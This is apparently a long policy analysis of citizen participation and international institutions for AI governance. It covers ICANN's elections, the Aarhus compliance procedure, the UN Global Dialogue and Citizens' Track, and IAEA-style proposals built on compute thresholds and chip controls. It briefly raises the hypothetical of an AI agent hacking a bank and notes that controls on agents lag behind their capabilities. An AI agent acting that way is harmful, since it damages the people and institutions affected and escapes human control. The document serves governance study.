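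The loudest complaint was that an organised group could capture so small an electorate. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), an independent review by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, a group of researchers from several regions, reports that registrations in Japan rose from 338 in late May to 38,931 by the end of July. Registrations in China rose from 71 on 19 July to 33,670 twelve days later, though few of the applicants activated their membership. Japanese civil society groups objected that large corporations and a government ministry were recruiting voters from the top down. Katoh, the candidate supported by the government and several large companies, won 78% of the region's votes.

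In Germany, internet activists and the news site Spiegel Online did the recruiting, and Germans made up 57% of Europe's registrations. The European winner, Müller-Maguhn, was the spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

Some of this was ordinary campaigning. Members of a Japanese group said they had checked the rules beforehand and found nothing against what they did. But people in the Asia-Pacific region who said how they had heard of the membership most often answered "at work", which is more worrying if their employers favoured a candidate. The vote in North America was also small enough that a single large company could have changed the result. Auerbach received 1,075 votes there and the runner-up 771, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000).

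Auerbach was also a fierce critic of ICANN, and his victory suggests that the organisation did not control the outcome. The Carter Center judged the election largely open, competitive and transparent, but could not vouch for the voters' list. In *The feasibility of global democracy*, Klein (2001) argued that the election cast doubt on strong claims that global democracy is impossible. The election remains the closest precedent for the elected world parliament that some campaigners want.

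### Why ICANN dropped the elections

The board had written the rules authorising the election to expire as soon as it was over. Any further election would need a new decision by the board, on which the five elected directors were a minority.

Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, argued against electing directors by a global public vote in his *President's Report* (2002). He wrote that the world had no common electoral roll and no consistent way to verify identity, and that voters might choose directors for reasons unrelated to keeping the internet stable. The issue had also taken up much of the time and money of ICANN, a small organisation. Lynn thought governments had a better claim to represent the public than "a few thousands of self-selected voters", and wanted governments to select some of the directors.

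The independent review, by contrast, concluded that many of the technical problems could be fixed and recommended that users elect at least nine directors. ICANN's own study committee had suggested a compromise in which only domain name owners would vote, since they would be easier to verify.

The board decided the matter in Accra in March 2002. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) record its concern about "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". Müller-Maguhn proposed that the coming reforms should at least include a way to choose successors to the directors elected by users, but the board rejected this by 12 votes to 5. It then voted 14 to 1, with two abstentions, for a system built on local user groups. Auerbach voted against and Müller-Maguhn abstained, but the other three elected directors voted in favour. In *Diary*,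 Auerbach (2002) complains that directors had received most of the meeting's resolutions only a few hours in advance and that the public had not seen them at all.

A reform committee rejected Lynn's idea of giving governments board seats in place of the users' vote, according to Mondaq's *ICANN committee refines governance reform proposal*. ICANN instead created a 15-member advisory committee. Five regional organisations of local user groups choose ten of the members, and a nominating committee chooses the other five.

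The committee's advice does not bind the board. Since 2010, however, the organised user community has chosen one of the board's 16 voting directors. In 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining supervision of ICANN, the committee became one of five groups that can jointly reject the budget or remove the board. But ordinary internet users no longer vote for a director, and most have probably never heard of the committee.

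### Complaints under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, a say in certain environmental decisions and a review in court. Governments negotiated it, and only they and the EU can vote at its meetings. In 2002 the governments set up a Compliance Committee, which now has nine independent experts. Governments and environmental NGOs can both nominate candidates, but the governments elect them.

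A complainant does not need a lawyer, citizenship of the country concerned or proof of personal harm. The procedure runs as follows.

1. **Complaint.** A person or group writes to the committee, explains which part of the convention the government has broken and attaches evidence.
2. **Admission.** The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable. It also considers whether the complainant could have used the national courts, unless they are too slow or offer no real remedy.
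3. **Reply and hearing.** The government has up to five months to respond. Both sides can then put their case to the committee and comment on its draft findings.
4. **Findings.** The committee decides whether the government has complied and recommends changes. The member governments vote on whether to endorse its findings at a meeting held every few years. They can also issue a caution or suspend a member's rights under the treaty.

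In December 2008 Robert Latimer, who lived in north-east England, and two environmental groups complained about the UK. Their case began with a licence that let the Port of Tyne dump contaminated mud at sea. They argued that challenging such a decision in court cost too much, because in England the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs. The Aarhus Convention requires that court procedures not be "prohibitively expensive".

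In 2010 the committee agreed with them about costs, and the member governments endorsed its findings the following year. In April 2013 new rules in England and Wales capped the costs a losing claimant would usually have to pay in such cases at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. The committee had no power to cancel the licence.

The European Commission also deserves some of the credit. It was suing the UK over the same costs under EU law and, unlike the committee, could eventually ask a court to impose fines. The complaint from a resident and two charities helped to change national law within five years, but the British government later let judges raise the caps in individual cases, and in 2021 the treaty's members found that the UK was still not fully complying.

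Powerful members can resist for longer. In 2017 the committee found that the EU gave the public too little access to its courts. The EU refused to endorse the finding, and the members postponed their decision until 2021, when they endorsed it after the EU had changed its law. At the same meeting, they suspended Belarus's rights under the convention for closing down an environmental group, and Belarus left the next year.

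### Which features could carry over to AI

Writing the ILO's voting rule into an AI treaty would be easier than finding delegates to fill the public's seats. Employers and unions were already organised when they joined the ILO, with staff, money and, on the workers' side, the ability to strike. AI companies are well organised too, but the people who use their products have no comparable federation. Choosing the public's delegates by lottery would help with the problem that Belarus and China pose at the ILO, because governments would no longer nominate them. A budget could pay for expert staff, but it is hard to see what would give these delegates a union's bargaining power.

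The ILO's rule about parliaments depends much less on organised groups. An AI treaty could similarly require each government to put a citizens' assembly's recommendations before its parliament within a year. This would give the assembly a formal route to lawmakers even in countries whose governments disliked the recommendations, although a parliament could still reject them.

The Aarhus procedure is the easiest of the three for an individual to use, but governments would first have to agree on rights whose breach people could complain about. One might be a right to see the results of a government's safety tests on frontier AI. A committee could check whether the government had published the results much more easily than it could judge whether the model was safe. Organised groups would still matter, as they did in Latimer's case, because most people lack the time and knowledge to pursue a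 complaint for years.

ICANN's authority would be the hardest to reproduce. A company that wants to run a top-level domain such as .com must be listed in the internet's central directory, so ICANN can enforce many of its rules through contracts. AI developers don't need to be listed in any such directory to release a model. So few people voted partly because ICANN's task is narrow and technical. A body for AI would probably attract more voters, but companies and governments would also have more reason to recruit them.

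A founding treaty could at least stop the board from removing the public's seats. ICANN's users lost their seats through a decision by 17 directors, only five of whom they had elected.

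## The UN Global Dialogue on AI and the proposed Citizens' Track

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a worldwide United Nations forum, first met in Geneva in July 2026. A scientific panel informs the Dialogue, which has no power to make rules. A group of campaigners wants to attach citizens' assemblies to the Dialogue. Their plan, the Citizens' Track, is at a much earlier stage, with a white paper, about 30 supporting organisations and no budget of its own.

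### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. It sets up two bodies and limits both to non-military uses of AI. Their work therefore excludes autonomous weapons, on which governments would have found it much harder to agree.

The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to take instructions from their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, none can work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

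The Panel summarises existing research in one main report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its mandate does not entitle it to test models or demand documents from companies, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. The Assembly approved the final list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Six months earlier, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, had not blocked the resolution that these experts were chosen to carry out.

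The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Panel's first report. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and reliable ways of controlling the agents are not keeping up. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policy, saying this would politicise the evidence.

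The second body, the Global Dialogue, meets once a year for up to two days and is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Participants do not vote. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly will hold the review during the session that opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the two bodies continue. The Panel's members have terms that run until February 2029, but the Dialogue has only one more meeting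 scheduled.

Governments therefore authorise both bodies, and only governments can change or abolish them. The UN has to support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. Donors may also fund travel for participants from developing countries.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 other organisations. These figures come from *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, gives a higher count of 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before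 taken part in any discussion on AI, presumably meaning international meetings devoted to the subject. Even if that number is too high, this breadth of participation is the best argument for holding the Dialogue at the UN, because the G7 and the earlier AI summits involved a much narrower range of countries.

Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI and for controls on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had excluded. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom on rules.

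Six months of consultation before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the computing power, skills and institutions that poorer countries lack. Most of the other groups put safety first. The other groups were companies, universities and NGOs, so the submissions don't show what the public wants, but they suggest that a forum's priorities depend on who sets the agenda.

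The only formal product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist between countries.
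- Governance must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are broad enough for almost any government to accept, but the third has less support than it seems to. The legal scholars read the statements delegations had submitted and found that those from Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. They think the Dialogue is more likely to produce commitments on access to the technology.

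The Dialogue's legitimacy comes from including every country, but this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. Joris de Mooij describes this underlying problem in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### How outsiders took part

Organisations outside government could send written submissions, attend, and sign up in advance to speak. The programme for the first morning, as listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set aside two hours for governments and one for everybody else. NGOs had better access here than they get at most UN meetings.

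In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups praised the Dialogue's co-chairs but found few chances to engage directly with governments. They also thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice. Their requests for 2027 include such basic things as help with visas, confirmation when the organisers put someone on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel.

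The day after the Dialogue, 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments, met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss what should follow. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that four breakout groups reached much the same diagnosis: the UN had created places to talk, but nobody could tell how outsiders' contributions affected the outcome.

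All of these people came on behalf of organisations. Someone without one could watch the Dialogue online but had no formal way into it.

### Bridgetown and the calendar for 2027

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot do these things alone. He asked governments to develop it within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

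"Oversight" may be too strong a word for what the UN has in mind. Before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions. Many have little to build on; citing a World Bank report, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the source for these figures and remarks, the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

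Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted firmer measures. In answer to an interviewer's questions, she said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch should be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could stop selling there instead of complying. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly suggested by video that companies should accept a set of AI security principles before they get access to markets. Developers would be much more reluctant to lose access to the EU's market.

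Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. Citizens have no role in the framework as he described it.

Two meetings in 2027 matter for the proposed Citizens' Track. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May, alongside an existing UN forum on science and technology. Switzerland will host the other meeting in Geneva, the next in the series of AI summits that began in the UK in 2023 and continued in South Korea, France and India. The UN does not control that summit, so its hosts can invite whom they like and do not need 193 governments to approve the programme.

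### The People's Panel of 2023

The Citizens' Track grew partly out of the People's Panel on AI, a small trial at the first of those summits. Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lottery to reflect the population of England. None of them needed experience of AI policy. They spent four days following the summit and questioning experts, and their recommendations included a global governing body for AI that would bring citizens together with governments and impartial experts.

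The panel's recommendations could not have changed the summit's joint declaration, which the 28 countries published on the first day, before the panel had finished. Davies, who led the project, says the panel added depth to the summit's discussions and let experts hear what worried the public. He says the 2025 classroom discussions in England had a larger effect, changing government standards. This is probably because a ministry had commissioned those discussions and was waiting for the results, while nobody at the summit had promised the panel anything.

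The trial is evidence that eleven people from one country can learn enough about AI governance in four days to say sensible things about it. It cannot show that the same approach would work across dozens of languages, or that governments would listen.

### Five designs for asking the world

In September 2024, Connected by Data published *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, an options paper with five designs for holding such deliberation on a larger scale.

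1. **A citizens' review of summits and scientific reports.** A panel follows an official meeting or reads an official report and responds to it, as the People's Panel did. It is quick and fairly cheap, but the officials have already chosen the subject.
2. **An independent global assembly.** Organisers choose people by lottery from around the world, and the group works on its own question for weeks or months. The climate assembly linked to COP30 is the nearest precedent. This design gives citizens the most control and needs the most money.
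3. **Distributed dialogues.** Local groups in many countries run their own discussions with the same materials, and someone combines the results. Many more people can take part, though the quality will vary and volunteers tend to attract people who already care.
4. **Online collective intelligence.** Participants post short statements and vote on one another's, and software maps where they agree. Thousands can join, provided that they have internet access.
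5. **AI questions in other deliberations.** A citizens' assembly on health or education, say, spends some of its time on AI. This saves the cost of a new process and keeps the discussion close to people's lives, but leaves little time for questions about frontier models.

Davies and Colom (2025) use the paper to argue, in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, that a standing role for citizens in the UN Dialogue is practical. One approach they cite from it is to send citizen rapporteurs into officials' discussions. They wrote this nine months before the first Dialogue, which did not adopt it.

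### What the Citizens' Track would add

The current plan combines the second and third designs and connects them to official meetings. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a July 2026 white paper by Davies, Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson, proposes community assemblies at the bottom, cross-border deliberation at the top, and docking points through which the results reach decision-makers.

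Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes three formats, which differ in length, recruitment and preparation, among other things: brief local conversations, community assemblies that take more time and follow a clearer structure, and citizens' assemblies, which are the most formal. A village group or a trade union branch could run either of the first two. At the July workshop in Geneva, participants advised the organisers to fit each assembly to local customs about who speaks, when and for how long. This should bring in people who would never answer a letter from the organiser of a civic lottery, but it also means that the local assemblies will not be representative samples.

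The Citizens' Track could connect to the Dialogue in quite modest ways. In his submission to the Dialogue, Davies suggests input to the agenda before the meeting, slots on the main agenda, and live video links through which local groups could question experts at the event. He also wants someone to track how public input shaped the discussions and tell the participants, which would address the complaint from the July meeting that nobody could see what happened to outsiders' contributions.

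Citizens' views could also reach the UN process through the Scientific Panel. Davies and Colom want the Panel to collect evidence on public attitudes and on how AI affects people. Because the Panel reviews existing research, it could cite a well-run deliberation without any change to its mandate. It would have to be selective, because a review of more than 320 pieces of international evidence on what people think of AI found mixed quality and patchy coverage of marginalised groups.

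The organisers hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the May 2027 Dialogue. According to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), at the end of July 2026 they had no dedicated budget and were designing a "delivery unit" to run the project. In September they held workshops to write a toolkit for the assemblies. Holding hundreds of assemblies in the remaining eight months is very ambitious, even with the partners from Uganda, India and Latin America listed on the Citizens' Track on AI website.

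### From a local assembly to the Dialogue and back

No recommendation has yet gone through the whole process, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a clinic in Kisumu, in western Kenya, has started using a chatbot to advise patients.

1. A local women's group brings 30 residents together for two days. They hear from a nurse, a software developer and some patients. They recommend that no clinic should use such a chatbot until somebody has tested it in Dholuo, the main local language, and published the results.
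2. The county health department can act on this straight away for its own clinics. Davies's submission argues that affected communities should take decisions at the lowest possible level, so the recommendation should not have to go to New York first.
3. The organisers record the recommendation in a shared format that groups elsewhere can search. Connected by Data has begun work on a multilingual data standard for this. It turns out that assemblies in Peru and Nepal have asked for something similar.
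4. A transnational assembly, with members from many countries, takes up the combined request. It questions members of the Scientific Panel about the cost of such tests and redrafts the recommendation: developers should publish safety results for every language in which they market a model.
5. The Dialogue's co-chairs receive the new version while they are still choosing topics, and give it a slot. This is the docking point. A member of the transnational assembly presents the recommendation, and governments respond on the record.
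6. The co-chairs include it in their summary. If enough governments agree, it also goes into the "common understandings".
7. The Citizens' Track tells the residents of Kisumu what each government said. A year later they can check whether anyone has tested the clinic's chatbot.

The example is an easy one because the Panel has already taken an interest in the subject. In a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the Panel noted that it is useful for countries to test AI systems in their own languages because this reveals where the systems are unsafe. A demand to stop training larger models would be much harder to advance.

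Most of the power in this chain lies in steps 3 and 4. If 300 assemblies make five recommendations each, someone has to reduce 1,500 recommendations to the handful that fit into a two-day meeting. Whoever groups them decides whether "test it in Dholuo" and "don't let a machine replace the nurse" count as the same concern. Participants at the July workshop asked for feedback loops and shared design of the process, which would help, but the organisers had not yet settled who would run the process. Connected by Data is the interim secretariat. Nobody outside the coalition gave it that mandate, and residents who think it has distorted their recommendation cannot appeal.

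Step 5 needs less political effort than one might expect. Under resolution 79/325 the co-chairs already choose the main topics, and the co-chairs for 2027 must take account of "contributions from other stakeholders" when they look for common understandings. Two willing ambassadors could therefore create a docking point for May without a new resolution. But each Dialogue has new co-chairs, who would not be bound by their predecessors' promise. A lasting docking point would have to be written into the Dialogue's terms of reference when the Assembly reviews them, which would require the support of governments that are reluctant to be questioned by their own citizens.

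### What a docking point is worth in a forum without powers

Even if the process works as planned, the governments in New York could thank the assembly and then do nothing. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, raised this objection before the 2025 Paris summit. It wrote that a global citizens' assembly "sounds like a great idea on the surface", but that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level. It instead proposed local and regional assemblies on AI, and citizens' assemblies for EU policy, since the EU can pass laws.

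Ireland's experience supports the objection. The Irish government had to respond to its citizens' assembly, and it also had the power to act on the recommendations by calling a referendum. The "common understandings" of the Dialogue's co-chairs will not bind anyone, so the co-chairs could reply carefully to every recommendation and still be unable to act on it.

The white paper relies on "social license, community audit and hard civic power" for accountability, rather than on the Dialogue's powers. This means that companies and governments need the public to tolerate AI, local people can check whether promises have been kept, and organised groups can put pressure on those who break them. The paper also places value on people learning about AI and influencing decisions in their own schools and clinics, and it describes local communities as allies for governments that want to act.

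This is a fair reply, but it greatly weakens the case for linking local groups to the UN. The women's group in Kisumu could put pressure on the county health department without any such link, and DemocracyNext would welcome that. The white paper also makes a much stronger claim, that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". Neither the People's Panel nor the classroom discussions in England can support this claim, because neither involved a dispute between governments. Powerful states caused the gridlock at the WTO and over Iran, and 30 people in Kisumu seem unlikely to change those states' positions.

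A docking point can put a subject on the agenda that governments would have left off. It can also make governments answer in public, which gives journalists and opposition parties at home something to quote. It gives scattered local groups a reason to discuss the same question at the same time, which Davies offers as one of its main benefits. Without a docking point, hundreds of assemblies would produce hundreds of reports that no official had agreed to read. These gains are similar to those an NGO gets from a good speaking slot, except that the speaker could claim to represent a process open to ordinary people.

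A forum that hears citizens and ignores them may look more legitimate than before, without the participating governments and companies conceding anything. Davies and Colom have a similar worry about technology firms, which could usefully pay for citizens' input but might also co-opt it. The Citizens' Track needs money soon, and few funders are interested in both AI and assemblies. Participants at the July workshop recommended a mix of funders, with local money for local assemblies to keep them independent.

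Davies also asks the UN to include affected communities in any mechanism for reviewing commitments. This may be the most useful idea in his submission, because checking a specific promise takes far less authority than making a rule. But the Dialogue has not produced any commitments to review. Guterres's framework might provide some if governments write it and include the transparency requirements he listed.

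The Swiss summit could be a better place to start. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say when they would consider a risk intolerable. A citizens' assembly could ask those companies, by name and in front of their governments, whether they had done so. Switzerland could give the assembly an hour on the programme without asking the UN General Assembly, but only at its own summit, since another country will host the next one.

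## A new intergovernmental agency for AI on the IAEA model

The UN Dialogue can discuss dangerous AI models but cannot send inspectors to examine them. Other proposals focus on inspection, and many are based partly on the IAEA. In 2023, academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and António Guterres, suggested an "IAEA for AI". A candidate to succeed Guterres has since likened AI regulation to nuclear controls.

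The early suggestions rarely explained what the inspectors would look at. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tried to address this by proposing four connected institutions. National rules would govern developers, and an international agency would check those rules. An agreement among chip-producing countries would keep advanced chips from states outside the system. The United States and its allies would build frontier models together.

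### National rules triggered by computing power

Under the national rules, a government would put extra requirements on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The threshold is based on compute because developers can calculate it before training. A model's capabilities would be a more direct measure, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

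A company planning a run above the threshold would first notify its government. In time it would also have to submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear power plant does. It would have to protect the model from theft. In 2024 no company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs. Owners of large data centres would report how much they were using their chips, so that nobody could train a large model in secret. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator could block its release.

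Belfield presents all this as small extensions to rules that already existed or were on the way, which was too optimistic about the United States. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the country with the most frontier developers lost the federal rule that the scheme was meant to build on.

### The agency

The International AI Agency would turn national rules into common standards, check that companies and countries kept to them, and help other countries get access to the technology. The last job is modelled on the IAEA, which must promote nuclear energy as well as police it. Helping with access gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join, but it also gives the agency an interest in the growth of the industry it inspects.

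Belfield wants the agency to grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models in Britain, Japan and elsewhere. The institutes would first agree on how to run particular tests, and governments would then adopt those methods as standards at the AI summits. A permanent secretariat could follow up between meetings. The agency's first checks would mostly involve reading documents. For example, if a company had promised a certain level of security for models above a certain capability, the agency could check whether that security was in place when the model arrived.

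Inspectors would not visit data centres until much later, and they would have limited access. They might check randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring features, without looking at the model or its data. Belfield is cautious about inspections because of the history of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. In the 1990s American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied against a plan to add inspections to the treaty, and the United States rejected the plan in 2001.

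The membership would also differ from the IAEA's. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA, but Belfield thinks an AI agency would most likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of the rivalry between the two countries, China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He may well be right, but an inspectorate would lose much of its purpose if it could not visit one of the two countries where companies build frontier models. American developers could reasonably object to slowing down while their Chinese competitors are not inspected.

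### Why chips are the lever

A government could refuse to join the agency, or join and then ignore it. To address this, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement is modelled on a clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that allows nuclear exports only to states under IAEA safeguards. A country that lost access to the chips could regain it by complying again.

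Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each item on the main control list for nuclear-related goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips, so the agreement would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

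Stockpiling AI chips doesn't help for long, because each new generation makes the last one uncompetitive. Training frontier models with them is also hard to hide. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need data centres that draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

The members would begin with a register that tracks each chip from manufacture to disposal. Belfield thought that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Manufacturers could later build controls into the chips. One method checks a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if someone has smuggled the chip from Europe to China. (Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, but light needs more than 20 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the smuggling would be easier to detect than his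 figure suggests.) A chip could also stop working unless it kept receiving a valid certificate, or refuse to start a large training run until several parties had approved it, which would give those parties a veto over frontier AI.

These measures work best on countries that import chips and have no other source. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent them. They work badly on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and train many of the leading models. If the American government dropped its own rules, the other members would have to cut off American companies, but Belfield notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. The agreement would therefore most constrain countries where few people build frontier models.

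The United States might also trade away this leverage. Belfield expected its chip export controls to last because both parties supported them. In December 2025, however, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. A country that can buy such chips has little reason to accept inspections to get them.

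Taiwan is a further difficulty. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The problem can probably be solved, since IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

### The allied project

Belfield's fourth institution would train frontier models itself, in very large data centres that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would pay for together. He expects the cost of a frontier cluster to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies could risk. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter jet, because AI has military uses and the partners would want to keep rivals out. He admits that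 the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

He ranks the project against a purely private one and a purely national one. It comes first on five of seven properties, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and the one for legitimacy depends on whose acceptance counts. People in India or Nigeria, for example, may see little difference in legitimacy between a project run by the United States alone and one it runs with its allies.

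### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a different body in 2023, an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether a country's regulator had adequate rules and enforced them, and would leave the inspection of companies to that regulator. Belfield sees the two plans as points on a spectrum because his agency would also rely on national regulators, though it might also send in its own inspectors.

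Trager's plan draws on aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but does not inspect the aircraft. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. Under Trager's plan, certified countries would ban imports of goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also refuse to export chips to that country.

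This proposal is less demanding for governments than Belfield's agency. A country that would never let foreigners into its data centres might let them read its regulator's files. But the audit would then depend on how good the regulator is. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA's inspectors, and an auditor who saw only paperwork would be less likely to detect one. The import ban would also become harder to apply as AI spreads. If programmers everywhere use AI to write software, customs officers would have to trace the origin of nearly everything with a chip in it. The exporting country could also complain to the WTO about the ban.

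### A treaty with power to order a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and combines parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, as well as their developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because development could otherwise continue.

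This gives an international body much more direct power over a company than Belfield's agency would have, so the institutes' voting rule matters a great deal. If every institute had to agree to a pause, the government whose company was under scrutiny could block it. Reverse consensus, the WTO rule under which a decision stands unless everyone opposes it, would prevent such a veto. Governments accepted that rule for trade disputes, but probably few would accept it for a technology they consider vital to their security.

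Experts also disagree on where the threshold should be. Scholefield and colleagues compare laws with treaty proposals by Trager's group, by the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge and by the campaign group PauseAI. The last column uses Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

| Training threshold | Law or proposal | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 1/20,000 |
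| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge | 1/200 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 1/20 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, PauseAI | Half |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The revoked US order, a California bill that the governor vetoed | Five times |

The lowest threshold would cover GPT-2, a model from 2019. Some proposals add further steps. Bilge, for example, would allow models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

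Auditors would also have trouble deciding which risks are unacceptable. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's testing institute as saying that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. He therefore wants tests designed to persuade policymakers that a pause is justified. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their model is safe. With tests this weak, the choice between the two approaches could decide most cases, since a model whose safety is in doubt would usually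 go ahead under Righetti's approach and wait under Miotti and Wasil's.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI is software. Enriched uranium is heavy, radioactive and difficult to produce, and an inspector can weigh it to check whether any is missing. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and can run the copy on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download.

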